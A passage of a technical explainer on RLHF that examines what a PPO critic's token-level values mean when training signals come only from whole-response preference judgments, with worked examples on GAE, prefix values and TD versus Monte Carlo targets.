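# Can token-level critics learn meaningful intermediate values from whole-response human judgments?

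## How a critic is trained from one judgment per response

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its output. Developers use it when people can tell a better answer from a worse one but cannot write a formula for a good answer. People judge complete responses, but a language model produces a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the training algorithm of the early RLHF systems, needs a number for every token. To compute this number, PPO uses a second network, the critic, also called the value network or value model. At each point in the response, the critic predicts the reward still to come.

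The critic is trained on one score per finished response, and annotators do not rate partial responses. The score comes from another network, which developers have fitted to the annotators' choices. What the critic's intermediate values can represent depends on which information from those choices the score retains.

### From a choice between two responses to a score

Annotators compare responses because grading them consistently is harder. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) reported that people struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when giving absolute scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores in synthetic tests.

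A comparison reduces many differences between two responses to a single choice. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) includes an example on which annotators disagreed. A Reddit user had written about dreading a wedding-dress fitting without a mother there. One summary attributed to the writer a doubt that the post never states. The other was accurate throughout but missed the gist. Four annotators preferred the first summary and three preferred the second. Each recorded only that preference, without marking the inaccurate words or where material was missing.

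Developers then fit a reward model, a language model that reads a prompt $x$ and a finished response $y$ and outputs one number, $R(x,y)$. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, under which the chance that an annotator prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

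A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 means 88%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the annotator actually made, averaged over all comparisons:

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Minimizing it pushes the preferred response's score up and the other's down, most strongly where the reward model had the order wrong.

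Since only the gap between scores matters, adding the same constant to every score changes nothing (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers therefore have to pick a zero point; Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged 0. A score of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 that an annotator would prefer the response to one that scores 0 on the same prompt, not a probability or a fraction of a perfect answer. These odds apply only within a prompt, because annotators never compare answers to different prompts, and the loss would not change if every answer to one prompt gained three points.

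The score is also a noisy estimate of what people think of a response. In OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), annotators ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. The annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of the annotators they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other annotators with 69.6%. The annotators also graded each response's quality from 1 to 7 and marked faults such as invented facts, but the reward model's loss uses only the ranking.

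### One score spread over many decisions

Once the reward model is fixed, the language model being trained generates its own responses. In reinforcement learning, this model is the policy, which assigns a probability to each possible next token. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation within the standard framework of sequential decisions. The state is the prefix, meaning the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. The transition is deterministic because the chosen token is added to the end of the prefix. For a response of $T$ tokens, $s_t$ denotes the prefix just before token $y_t$, so $s_1$ is the prompt alone.

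Ouyang and colleagues describe the same process more coarsely, as a "bandit environment" in which the policy receives a prompt, gives a response, and gets one reward, and then the episode ends. Both descriptions are correct, but annotators judge only the whole response, which the bandit description treats as a single action, while the critic has to estimate a value at each token.

The reward model's score arrives with the last token. Stiennon and colleagues state in a footnote that their reward model gives nothing at intermediate steps. What earlier tokens do carry is the KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the probabilities of the original model, which developers keep as a frozen reference copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Writing $\pi$ for the current policy and $\beta$ for the size of the charge, the reward at each token is

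$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} \;+\; \begin{cases} R(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{if } t < T \end{cases}$$

The penalty keeps the policy from drifting into kinds of text that the reward model never saw in training, where its scores mean little. The penalty for a single token is usually small. Ouyang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.02, so a token that has become 1.65 times as probable as it was under the original model lowers the reward by 0.01. A token that has become less probable raises it slightly.

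Three definitions follow from these rewards. The return from a prefix is the sum of all rewards from that point to the end, $G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$. Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards, but RLHF normally does not, so the final score counts in full at every token. The prefix value is the average return if the current policy continues from there:

$$V^\pi(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid s_t\,]$$

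And the advantage of a token is how much better it is than the policy's average choice at that prefix:

$$A^\pi(s_t, y_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid s_t, y_t\,] - V^\pi(s_t)$$

PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable, and it limits how much each round of updates can change these probabilities. Computing the advantages requires the value of each prefix. These values are unknown, so the critic estimates them.

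### What the critic is and what it learns from

The critic is a language model whose final layer produces a single number at each position, rather than a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the policy's does. Because such models process text from left to right, each number depends only on the text up to that position. One pass over a finished response therefore yields a value for every prefix.

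Stiennon and colleagues, and later Ouyang and colleagues, started the critic as a copy of the reward model. This helps the critic recognize good responses, but it starts with no training on unfinished ones because the comparison loss scored only complete responses. Stiennon and colleagues also compared a separate critic with one that shared a network with the policy, as in the work of Ziegler and colleagues, and the separate critic led to higher reward. One reason they give for separating the two is that the critic's updates can otherwise damage the policy early in training.

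The step from values to advantages goes through the temporal-difference error, or TD error. It compares the critic's prediction at one prefix with the reward that follows plus the prediction at the next prefix:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $V$ without a superscript is the critic's estimate, and its value after the last token is 0 because no reward remains. If the critic were exact, each TD error would equal the advantage of the token just written. With an imperfect critic it inherits the critic's mistakes. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the standard remedy, adds up the TD errors from the current token to the end and gives later ones less weight:

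$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots + \lambda^{T-t}\,\delta_T$$

The setting $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, only the first TD error remains in the sum. At 1, each later prediction is added once and subtracted once, so they cancel and leave $\hat{A}_t = G_t - V(s_t)$, the actual return minus the critic's prediction. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.95.

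The same quantity supplies the critic's own training label. Adding the estimated advantage back to the old prediction gives a target, and the critic learns by reducing its squared distance from that target at every prefix:

$$\hat{R}_t = \hat{A}_t + V_{\text{old}}(s_t), \qquad L_{\text{critic}} = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\big(V(s_t) - \hat{R}_t\big)^2\big]$$

The targets stay fixed while the critic trains on a batch of responses. The policy then changes and writes new responses. The critic now needs updating, because the value of a prefix is an average over the continuations the current policy would write. The reward model stays frozen throughout.

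### A response of five tokens

Suppose a user asks for a name for a grey cat and the policy answers "Perhaps Ash, or Smoke". We treat this as five tokens, with the comma as the third, and ignore the marker that ends a real response. The reward model scores the answer 1. With no KL penalty for now, the first four rewards are 0 and the fifth is 1. Suppose also that the critic predicts 0.5 from the prompt alone, 0.4 after "Perhaps", 0.7 after "Ash", 0.7 after the comma and 0.8 after "or".

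| Token | Critic's value just before it | TD error | Advantage, λ = 1 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Critic's label, λ = 1 | Critic's label, λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perhaps | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.434 | 1 | 0.934 |
| Ash | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.562 | 1 | 0.962 |
| , | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.276 | 1 | 0.976 |
| or | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.290 | 1 | 0.990 |
| Smoke | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.200 | 1 | 1.000 |

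Working backwards is the quickest way to reproduce the λ = 0.95 column. The last advantage is the last TD error, 0.2. The one before is 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.29, the one before that is 0 + 0.95 × 0.29 = 0.2755, and so on up to "Perhaps".

In the λ = 1 column, "Perhaps" has an advantage of 0.5, among the largest in the response, even though the critic's prediction fell after that word. The comma, which left the prediction unchanged, has an advantage of 0.3. Both are positive because the response scored higher than the critic had predicted at any point, and at λ = 1 each token receives the full difference between the score and the prediction. Lowering λ to 0.95 shrinks these numbers a little but doesn't change any of their signs.

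The labels matter more for what the critic can learn. At λ = 1 the label is the return, which is the same from every prefix because there is no reward before the last token. All five prefixes therefore get the label 1. The critic's training step pushes all five predictions up, and it pushes hardest on the one after "Perhaps" because that prediction was the lowest. If "Perhaps" was a weak opening that "Ash" made up for, the labels for this response don't show it.

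At λ = 0.95, the labels range from 0.934 to 1, but these differences come from the critic's own earlier predictions, not from annotators. How much the choice of λ affects learning is a separate question, and a bigger one in long responses. A KL penalty makes the labels differ even at λ = 1. If the penalty is 0.01 per token, the labels are 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, because later prefixes have fewer penalties ahead of them. The returns really do differ, so the critic should learn this, but the differences reflect distance from the original model, not which words people liked.

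### Where the design came from

Ziegler and colleagues combined most of these components in 2019, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Their annotators picked the best of four continuations, so the loss was a four-way version of the formula above. In the style tasks, each continuation was 24 tokens long. Stiennon and colleagues switched to pairs and a separate critic, for summaries of fewer than 48 tokens. Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to general instructions, with responses of up to about a thousand tokens. The annotators' task hardly changed over those three years, but the number of prefixes sharing one score rose from about two dozen to as many as a thousand.

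Many later systems dropped the critic and compared each response's score with those of other responses to the same prompt. Lambert says this is attractive because it saves the memory another large network would take up and avoids training a value function on top of a language model, for which research has not established best practices. The critic has since come back into use. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, point to VAPO, a 2025 method that keeps the critic and pretrains it before the policy starts to learn. VAPO is used to train reasoning models, where the final reward typically comes from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct, instead of a reward model. Success there does not establish that a critic can also succeed with human preferences.

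Recent surveys disagree about how good the critic's token-level values are. Besta and colleagues write that PPO's learned values assign credit to individual tokens more faithfully than methods without a critic. Shen and colleagues warn that under the sparse rewards typical of language-model training, the critic's targets can be noisy or poorly calibrated, which makes the advantages less reliable. The question is also unsettled in theory. In *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove bounds on how closely a critic can follow a changing policy, but they assume that the best-fitting critic matches the true prefix values on the states in question, which is in doubt for a large network trained with one score per response.

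In Lambert's comparison of model types, an outcome reward model predicts at every token whether a solution will turn out correct, but it trains on a single label copied across the whole response. A critic at λ = 1 with no KL penalty also trains on one label copied across each response, though its responses come from the current policy. In the cat-name answer, the prefixes "Perhaps" and "Perhaps Ash" therefore get the same label. The critic can learn to value them differently only from other responses that share or resemble one of these prefixes and received a different score.

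## What the value of an unfinished response should mean

Suppose the policy writes many answers that begin "Perhaps Ash", and the reward model scores them differently because they end differently. Each answer gives the critic one label for that prefix, and the critic can output only one number for it. Under squared error, the number with the lowest average loss is the mean of the labels. For a guess $v$ at prefix $s_t$, the loss splits into two parts:

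$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(G_t - v)^2 \mid s_t\big] = \operatorname{Var}_\pi(G_t \mid s_t) + \big(v - V^\pi(s_t)\big)^2$$

The cross term vanishes because returns deviate from their own mean by zero on average. The guess $v$ does not affect the variance, and the remaining term is zero when $v$ equals the prefix value. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) proves the general version, in which the guess can be any function of the text so far. So if a critic is trained on unlimited responses from the current policy, and its network is flexible enough to give every prefix its own number, it learns the correct prefix values even though every label is a score for a whole response.

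Squared error leads the critic to the mean return, whereas absolute error would lead it to the median. Even a perfect critic has a squared-error loss above zero when answers from the same prefix get different scores. If half the answers score 1 and half score 0, the exact value of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, so a high loss alone does not show that a critic is bad.

Real training meets neither condition. After the first few tokens, the policy rarely generates the same prefix twice, so the critic has to average over prefixes that its network treats as similar. The argument gives a standard for judging critics, but whether any critic meets it has to be measured.

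### A mistaken opening can have the higher value

Suppose a user asks who wrote *Frankenstein*. The policy opens with "Mary Shelley" 60% of the time and with "Percy Shelley", which is wrong, 40% of the time. Each name counts as one token, and there is no KL penalty.

| Opening | How the answer continues | Chance under the current policy | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percy Shelley | Corrects the name to Mary | 80% | 1 |
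| Percy Shelley | Leaves the error | 20% | −2 |
| Mary Shelley | Stops there | 30% | 2 |
| Mary Shelley | Adds an invented story about the book | 70% | −1 |

The value after "Percy Shelley" is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.4. After "Mary Shelley" it is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.1, so a correct critic must assign the wrong name a higher value. The value of the prompt alone is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × (−0.1) = 0.1, which gives the wrong name an advantage of 0.3 and the right name an advantage of −0.2. PPO would make "Percy Shelley" more probable and raise the average score, because this policy does worse after the right name.

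The value of an unfinished response is not a grade for the text so far. It also isn't an annotator's opinion of the fragment, because annotators compared only finished answers. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that people find incomplete texts hard to compare and that most preference datasets contain no such comparisons.

The values also depend on the policy. If training makes the policy stop after "Mary Shelley" 70% of the time, the value of that prefix rises from −0.1 to 1.1, even though its text is the same. The right name has a higher value than the wrong one once the policy stops there more than 47% of the time.

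There is some evidence that knowing the policy helps a critic. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) trains critics that can read other responses to the same prompt, together with their rewards, and reports much greater accuracy than without them. Those responses carry information about the reward as well as the policy's habits, so the gain can't be attributed to knowing the policy alone. Nikulkov found that a frozen critic, trained only on a fixed preference dataset, supported PPO about as well as a critic that kept learning. This is weak evidence against policy dependence because the run used λ = 1, where the advantage is the return minus the critic's prediction, and an outdated prediction adds noise without changing the direction of the average update.

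Mathematics can show how much a value differs from a grade, because a step in a solution can be correct or incorrect regardless of what follows. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) wanted to train a model to grade steps, and they compared three sources of training labels: how often continuations from a step reached the right answer, another language model's judgments, and human annotation. They then tested the trained models on finding the first wrong step in a solution and on choosing the best of eight answers.

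| Source of step labels | Training samples | Finding wrong steps (average F1) | Choosing among eight answers (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight continuations from each step | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Another language model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Labels from continuations were marginally the best for choosing answers, though the differences in that last column are all small. They were the worst for finding errors, despite the larger dataset, and that gap is substantial. Zhang and colleagues attribute this gap to continuations that reach right answers from wrong steps and wrong answers from right ones, as in the *Frankenstein* example. When they kept only solutions where the continuations and the other language model agreed on where the error was, about 40% of the data remained.

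### How exact values change from token to token

Without a KL penalty, the value of a prefix is the average of the values one token later, weighted by the policy's probabilities. The expected change is therefore zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t) \mid s_t\big] = 0$$

In the *Frankenstein* example, the value changes by +0.3 with probability 0.4 and by −0.2 with probability 0.6, so the average change is zero. If the next token were expected to raise the value, the current value should already have been higher. Nikulkov proves this zero-average property by working backwards from the final score and taking the mean at each step. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

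This holds on average over the policy's choices, but the value can still change a lot within a single response. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from mathematics with verifiable rewards, meaning scores from an automatic check. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so the value of a prefix is its chance of success, which the paper estimates from repeated continuations. In one response, a correct step was followed by the false claim that an equation had only one solution, and the estimated chance of success fell by 0.992. In another, a correct counting step raised it by 0.430. Every prefix of a response had the same label in training, even though the prefixes' true values differed widely.

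Wang and colleagues also derive how much each token changes the value in this setting. Each token multiplies the odds of success by its probability among continuations that succeed, divided by its probability among those that fail.

$$\frac{V^\pi(s_{t+1})}{1 - V^\pi(s_{t+1})} = \frac{V^\pi(s_t)}{1 - V^\pi(s_t)} \times \frac{P_\pi(y_t \mid s_t, \text{success})}{P_\pi(y_t \mid s_t, \text{failure})}$$

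A token that is twice as probable in successful continuations as in unsuccessful ones raises the value from 0.5 to 0.67. A comma that is equally probable in both doesn't change it.

The variance of the final score also limits how much the value can change from token to token, and this holds for reward-model scores too. Each change averages zero whatever came before, so changes at different tokens are uncorrelated, and their expected squares add up to the variance of the final score. (The last change is from the value before the final token to the score itself.) In the *Frankenstein* example, the variance is 1.77, and the choice of name accounts for only 0.06 of it. In a 400-token response whose final score has a variance of 1, the typical change is about 0.05 per token. An exact critic can therefore be almost flat over long stretches, and it cannot make large jumps everywhere.

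The zero-change property is a useful check when the responses have not been sorted by outcome. Among responses that turned out well, exact values rise on average, because sorting by outcome uses information that the prefixes lack. Nikulkov found this pattern in a reward model trained to predict its own final score at every token. Early predictions were too low for the preferred responses and too high for the rejected ones, as exact values would also be. Nikulkov also found that the final score minus the prediction was positively correlated with the prediction. This result is more telling, because the correlation is zero for an exact conditional mean. A positive correlation means that the predictions were too close together, so where the model predicted a high score, the final score tended to be higher still.

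### What the KL penalty and the missing zero point do to values

With a KL penalty in the reward, the prefix value is the expected final score minus the expected charges still to come:

$$V^\pi(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R(x,y) \mid s_t\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{T} \log \frac{\pi(y_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k \mid s_k)} \;\Big|\; s_t\Big]$$

A single token's penalty can be negative, but the expected total penalty cannot, so the penalty never raises a value above the expected score. The value tends to rise as the response goes on because fewer penalties remain. At each step before the last token, the expected rise equals the expected penalty for the token being written.

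The effect can be large in long responses. If the penalty averages 0.002 per token, the value of a prefix with 300 tokens to go is 0.6 below its expected score, and the value of a prefix with 30 to go is 0.06 below. The value rises by 0.54 between those two points even if the expected score never changes. Someone who compares the critic's values with average reward-model scores would mistake this correct rise for an error, so the comparison has to include the penalties. Nikulkov avoided the problem by putting the penalty in the policy's loss instead of the reward, so the value predicts only the score.

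The reward model's arbitrary zero point for each prompt raises a different difficulty. Adding a constant $c(x)$ to every answer's score also adds it to every prefix value for that prompt. Changes between prefixes and advantages stay the same. So does the policy that would be best under the reward and the penalty together. As Rashid and colleagues set out, that policy has a closed form, which in the notation used here is

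$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A constant added to all scores multiplies the exponential and $Z(x)$ by the same factor and cancels.

The fitted reward model still outputs a particular level for each prompt, and the critic has to learn it. A value of 3 on one prompt and −0.1 on another doesn't mean that the first answer is going better. A critic can also look accurate on a mixed set of prompts by predicting each prompt's level, even if it can't distinguish two prefixes of the same response. With verifiable rewards, the level is meaningful because a value of 0.8 is an 80% chance of success on any prompt.

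### What a reward model outputs for a fragment

Theorem 1 of Rashid and colleagues shows that a reward model trained only on complete responses may assign any score to a prefix. Applying such a model directly to unfinished text is simpler than using a critic, but the theorem means that the resulting scores can't be relied on. Developers have used this method in reward-guided text generation, where scores for fragments steer an unchanged language model's choice of each next token.

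The proof treats a response's score as the sum of its token scores. Training constrains the total for each complete response, but infinitely many sets of token scores give the same total. One set gives the entire score to the last token and 0 to all the others. A reward model that scores tokens this way ranks finished responses perfectly, so no other reward model would have a lower training loss. But if it is used to guide generation, it has no effect on the language model's behavior until the final token.

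The theorem concerns what the loss determines. A real network might still produce sensible scores for fragments, because it began as a language model and processes fragments and full texts with the same weights. To test this, Rashid and colleagues took 40 pairs of human-written summaries and shortened the summaries in three quarters of the pairs. Two people chose the more promising summary in each pair, and the researchers compared their choices with the reward model's ranking. Agreement was 50% for summaries cut to a quarter of their length, 43% at half, 50% at three quarters, and 80% for complete ones. With about ten pairs at each length, these results can show little more than a difference between fragments and full texts.

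Nikulkov has firmer numbers from seven reward models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, all trained on the same preference data. Nikulkov tested whether the models' scores predicted which of two responses was labeled as better. At the final token, the ordinary reward models were right 84% to 94% of the time. Halfway through the responses, five of the seven were right 48% to 52% of the time, close to guessing, and the two largest reached 60%. With extra loss terms that trained every token's output to predict the final score, the largest model reached 88.9% halfway through. Ordinary training had therefore left most of the information in the first half of the responses unused. A critic that starts as a copy of an ordinary reward model begins with unreliable values for unfinished responses, but its own loss covers every prefix.

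Rashid and colleagues propose a different repair. They cut both responses in a comparison to the same length and train the reward model as if the annotator had preferred the beginning of the winner. Their Lemma 2 states what the scores then mean, given unlimited data and a sufficiently expressive model. For prefixes $a$ and $b$ of responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same prompt,

$$\sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = P_{\text{data}}\big(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, a, b\big)$$

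The difference between the scores of two prefixes, $a$ and $b$, gives the probability that, in the dataset, the finished response that began with $a$ beat the one that began with $b$. On Reddit summaries, guidance from this model earned an average reward of 2.36 from a separate reward model, compared with 1.57 for guidance from a reward model trained on full responses. On dialogues, the averages were −0.88 and −0.97, a difference well within the error.

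Even a large network may not meet the lemma's "sufficiently expressive" condition, because a model with one score per prefix cannot represent every pattern of winning chances. Suppose three openings each lead to three equally likely final scores: 2, 4 or 9 for the first, 1, 6 or 8 for the second, and 3, 5 or 7 for the third. If the higher score always wins, the first opening beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in five cases out of nine. Giving each opening a single score cannot reproduce this cycle. The lemma therefore holds exactly only when the winning chances for prefixes also fit a Bradley-Terry model.

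The chances also depend on which responses the dataset contains. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, criticize their own earlier method using a dataset of three comparisons, each against the same mediocre response. The best response beats it, but two poor responses with the same opening as the best one lose to it. That opening has therefore lost two comparisons out of three, and the method scores it below the mediocre response's opening.

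### Average completion, best completion or chance of winning

Rashid and colleagues (2025) argue that a prefix should have the score of its best possible completion. Checking every completion is impossible, so they train the model to make the score of a prefix equal the highest score among all prefixes that extend it by one token. Applying this condition repeatedly carries the score of the best complete response back to the start.

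They argue against the average with another small example. One opening is equally likely to lead to the best response, which scores 6, or to a terrible one, which scores −6. Its average is 0. A different opening always leads to a response that scores 4. Averaging favours the second opening and so steers away from the best response. They add that developers want to improve the policy, so it makes no sense to do that with a value that depends on the current policy.

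This objection is stronger for guided generation than for PPO. In guided generation, the language model is frozen and the scores come from its unguided continuations, so they are out of date as soon as guidance changes what it writes. PPO changes the policy in small steps and keeps updating the critic, so each step should be based on how the current policy will continue. In the *Frankenstein* example, the best completion scores 1 after "Percy Shelley" and 2 after "Mary Shelley", so the right name looks better by that measure. Yet if the policy chose the right name 70% of the time instead of 60%, and changed nothing else, its average score would drop from 0.1 to 0.05, because the right name improves the average only after the policy has learned to stop.

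Best-completion scores also differ in that they never rise as a response gets longer, since each new token can only rule completions out. They may barely distinguish prefixes when a model can apologize for an error and start again. In experiments by Rashid and colleagues, guidance by best completion achieved an average reward of 2.05 on Reddit summaries, compared with 1.15 for average completion and 1.56 for inherited labels. This result supports the best-completion definition for guided generation, although their model's different architecture and training procedure could account for some of the gain.

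Researchers choose between similar definitions when they label steps in mathematical solutions. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives the two usual formulas for $K$ sampled continuations: the fraction that reach the correct answer, or 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. The fraction estimates the prefix value. The any-success label depends on $K$. From a prefix with a 25% chance of success, at least one of eight continuations succeeds 90% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found that any-success labels trained better step graders than labels that required a higher share of successes. This makes sense if the aim is to grade correctness, because the policy often fails to reach the right answer from a sound step.

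Between the average and the best lies the value under the policy that would be optimal given the KL penalty. *W2S-AlignTree* (2025), which describes a method for steering generation with tree search, builds on this quantity. When the only score comes at the end, its equations work out to

$$V^*(s_t) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big) \mid s_t\big]$$

With a large $\beta$ this approaches the average value of completions under the original model, and with a small $\beta$ it approaches the value of the best completion. If the chances in the *Frankenstein* table are the original model's, then at $\beta = 0.02$, the setting in the InstructGPT paper, the values are 1.00 for "Percy Shelley" and 1.98 for "Mary Shelley", almost exactly those of the best completions. A critic trained on the current policy's responses estimates a different quantity until the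 policy is close to that optimum.

| Meaning of the prefix score | "Percy Shelley" | "Mary Shelley" | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average completion | 0.4 | −0.1 | Reward model and current policy |
| Best completion | 1 | 2 | Reward model |
| Chance that the finished answer beats one with the other opening | 60% | 40% | Reward model, current policy and the competing answer |

The chance of winning looks closest to what annotators expressed, since they chose between responses. But it requires an opponent, and it can't be calculated from the average scores alone. The two averages differ by 0.5, which would mean a 62% chance of winning if these were scores for two finished answers. For these openings the chance is 60%, because the Bradley-Terry curve flattens for large gaps. The two measures can even rank the openings differently. If an uncorrected "Percy Shelley" scored −5 instead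 of −2, the average for that opening would fall to −0.2, below the −0.1 for "Mary Shelley", but answers that began with the wrong name would still win 56% of the comparisons. An exact critic would rank the right name higher because the average reflects how bad the rare failures are, which has little effect on the number of wins.

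## Choosing the training target: final outcomes or the critic's own predictions

The *Frankenstein* example showed that a final score is a correct label for a prefix only on average, so a single score can be far from the true value. Developers can make labels less noisy by building them partly from the critic's own predictions for later prefixes. A good prediction reduces noise because it averages over many possible endings, but any error in the prediction becomes part of the label.

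At $\lambda = 1$ the label is the observed return, or Monte Carlo target. At $\lambda = 0$ it is the temporal-difference target, $r_t + V_{\text{old}}(s_{t+1})$, and values in between mix the two. Using the critic's own predictions in its labels is called bootstrapping.

### When predictions make better labels than outcomes

In an example task, every attempt starts with opening A or opening B, passes through a shared state C, and then succeeds (reward 1) or fails (reward 0). Out of ten attempts, one starts with A and succeeds. The other nine start with B, and four of them succeed.

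Monte Carlo learning averages the outcomes after each opening. It gives A a value of 1.0, based on a single attempt, and B a value of 0.44. Temporal-difference learning first estimates C's value as 0.5, because five of all ten attempts succeeded. Both openings always lead to C, so they also get 0.5. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the value of A would be 0.75, halfway between the two estimates.

If the chance of success from C is the same after either opening, 0.5 is a much better estimate for A because it uses ten outcomes. Monte Carlo's estimate of 1.0 has zero error on the one attempt that began with A, but that is little evidence about the next attempt. Temporal-difference learning instead finds the values that would be exact if each step's observed frequency were its true probability.

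In a standard demonstration, a marker starts in the middle of a row of five positions and moves left or right with equal probability until it leaves the row. It earns a reward of 1 only if it leaves on the right, so the true value of each position is the chance of that happening from there: 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 5/6, from left to right. Averaged over 100 runs, temporal-difference learning came closer to these values than Monte Carlo did from the same number of walks. Different walks pass through the same positions, so the predictions that temporal-difference learning uses as targets draw on evidence from many walks.

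Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, worked out exactly how much this sharing is worth. They assume a finite number of states, a lookup table with a separate estimate for each state, and independent attempts. Their starting point is the share of visits to a state $s'$ that come after a visit to $s$:

$$c(s,s') = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{visits to } s' \text{ after } s]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{all visits to } s']}$$

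The inverse trajectory pooling coefficient, written $\kappa(s)$ here, is a weighted average of these shares:

$$\kappa(s) = \sum_{s'} \mu_s(s')\,c(s,s'), \qquad \mu_s(s') \propto \mathbb{E}[\text{visits to } s' \mid \text{start at } s] \times \operatorname{Var}[\,r + V(\text{next state}) \mid s'\,]$$

The weights $\mu_s$ add up to 1. They are large for states that attempts from $s$ often visit and where the next step is very uncertain. Cheikhi and Russo's theorem says that, as the number of attempts grows,

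$$\frac{\text{mean squared error of temporal-difference learning at } s}{\text{mean squared error of Monte Carlo at } s} \;\longrightarrow\; \kappa(s)$$

In the example, all the uncertainty is in what happens after C. If a tenth of attempts start at A, a tenth of the visits to C come from A, so $\kappa(A) = 0.1$ and temporal-difference learning has a tenth of Monte Carlo's squared error at A. For B, $\kappa(B) = 0.9$ and temporal-difference learning reduces the error only slightly, because most of the evidence about C already comes from B.

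Cheikhi and Russo also simulated a task with 120 steps, five possible states at each step, and random transitions between steps. They used 2,000 attempts as training data. The mean squared error of the values was about 5 times smaller with temporal-difference learning, which is roughly what the theorem predicts if each starting state accounts for a fifth of the later visits.

Temporal-difference learning estimated the difference between the values of two starting states, which the paper calls an advantage, with up to 100 times less error than Monte Carlo. Attempts from both starts soon reach the same states, and temporal-difference learning uses the same estimates of those states' values for both, so errors in those estimates cancel when one starting value is subtracted from the other. Monte Carlo's error in the difference grew in proportion to the length of the task, while the error of temporal-difference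 learning stayed constant. PPO would benefit greatly from such a gain because it depends on small differences between the values of neighbouring prefixes.

There is a gain only if the paths of different attempts meet before the end. In another simulation, with 20 steps, Cheikhi and Russo kept attempts from different starts on separate paths up to a chosen step. The gain shrank as the paths met later, and the two methods gave identical estimates when the paths met only at the end.

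### Two different prefixes never merge

If the description of C in this example also includes the opening, C splits into two states, "A, then C" and "B, then C". The first has one visit and one success, so its value is 1.0. Temporal-difference learning therefore gives A a value of 1.0, the same as Monte Carlo. The attempts and their outcomes are the same as before, but the outcomes of attempts that began with B no longer affect A's value.

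A prefix is a state of this second kind because it contains every token written so far. Responses that begin "Sure, the capital is Canberra" and "Certainly, the capital is Canberra" have different prefixes from the first token on, even where their later words match. The prefixes for a prompt therefore form a tree, in which each prefix has exactly one predecessor and branches never rejoin after they separate.

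In a tree, every response that reaches a later prefix $s'$ passes through all the prefixes before it. So $c(s,s') = 1$ for every $s'$ that can follow $s$, and the average $\kappa(s)$ is 1 whatever the weights are. By Cheikhi and Russo's theorem, temporal-difference learning would have no advantage for a lookup table.

The theorem is about the limit of many attempts, but in a tree the two methods agree exactly on any amount of data. Let $n(s)$ be the number of collected responses that pass through prefix $s$, and leave out the KL penalty. Just before the last token, both methods average the final scores. One token earlier, temporal-difference learning averages the estimates of the next prefixes, weighted by how often each one followed:

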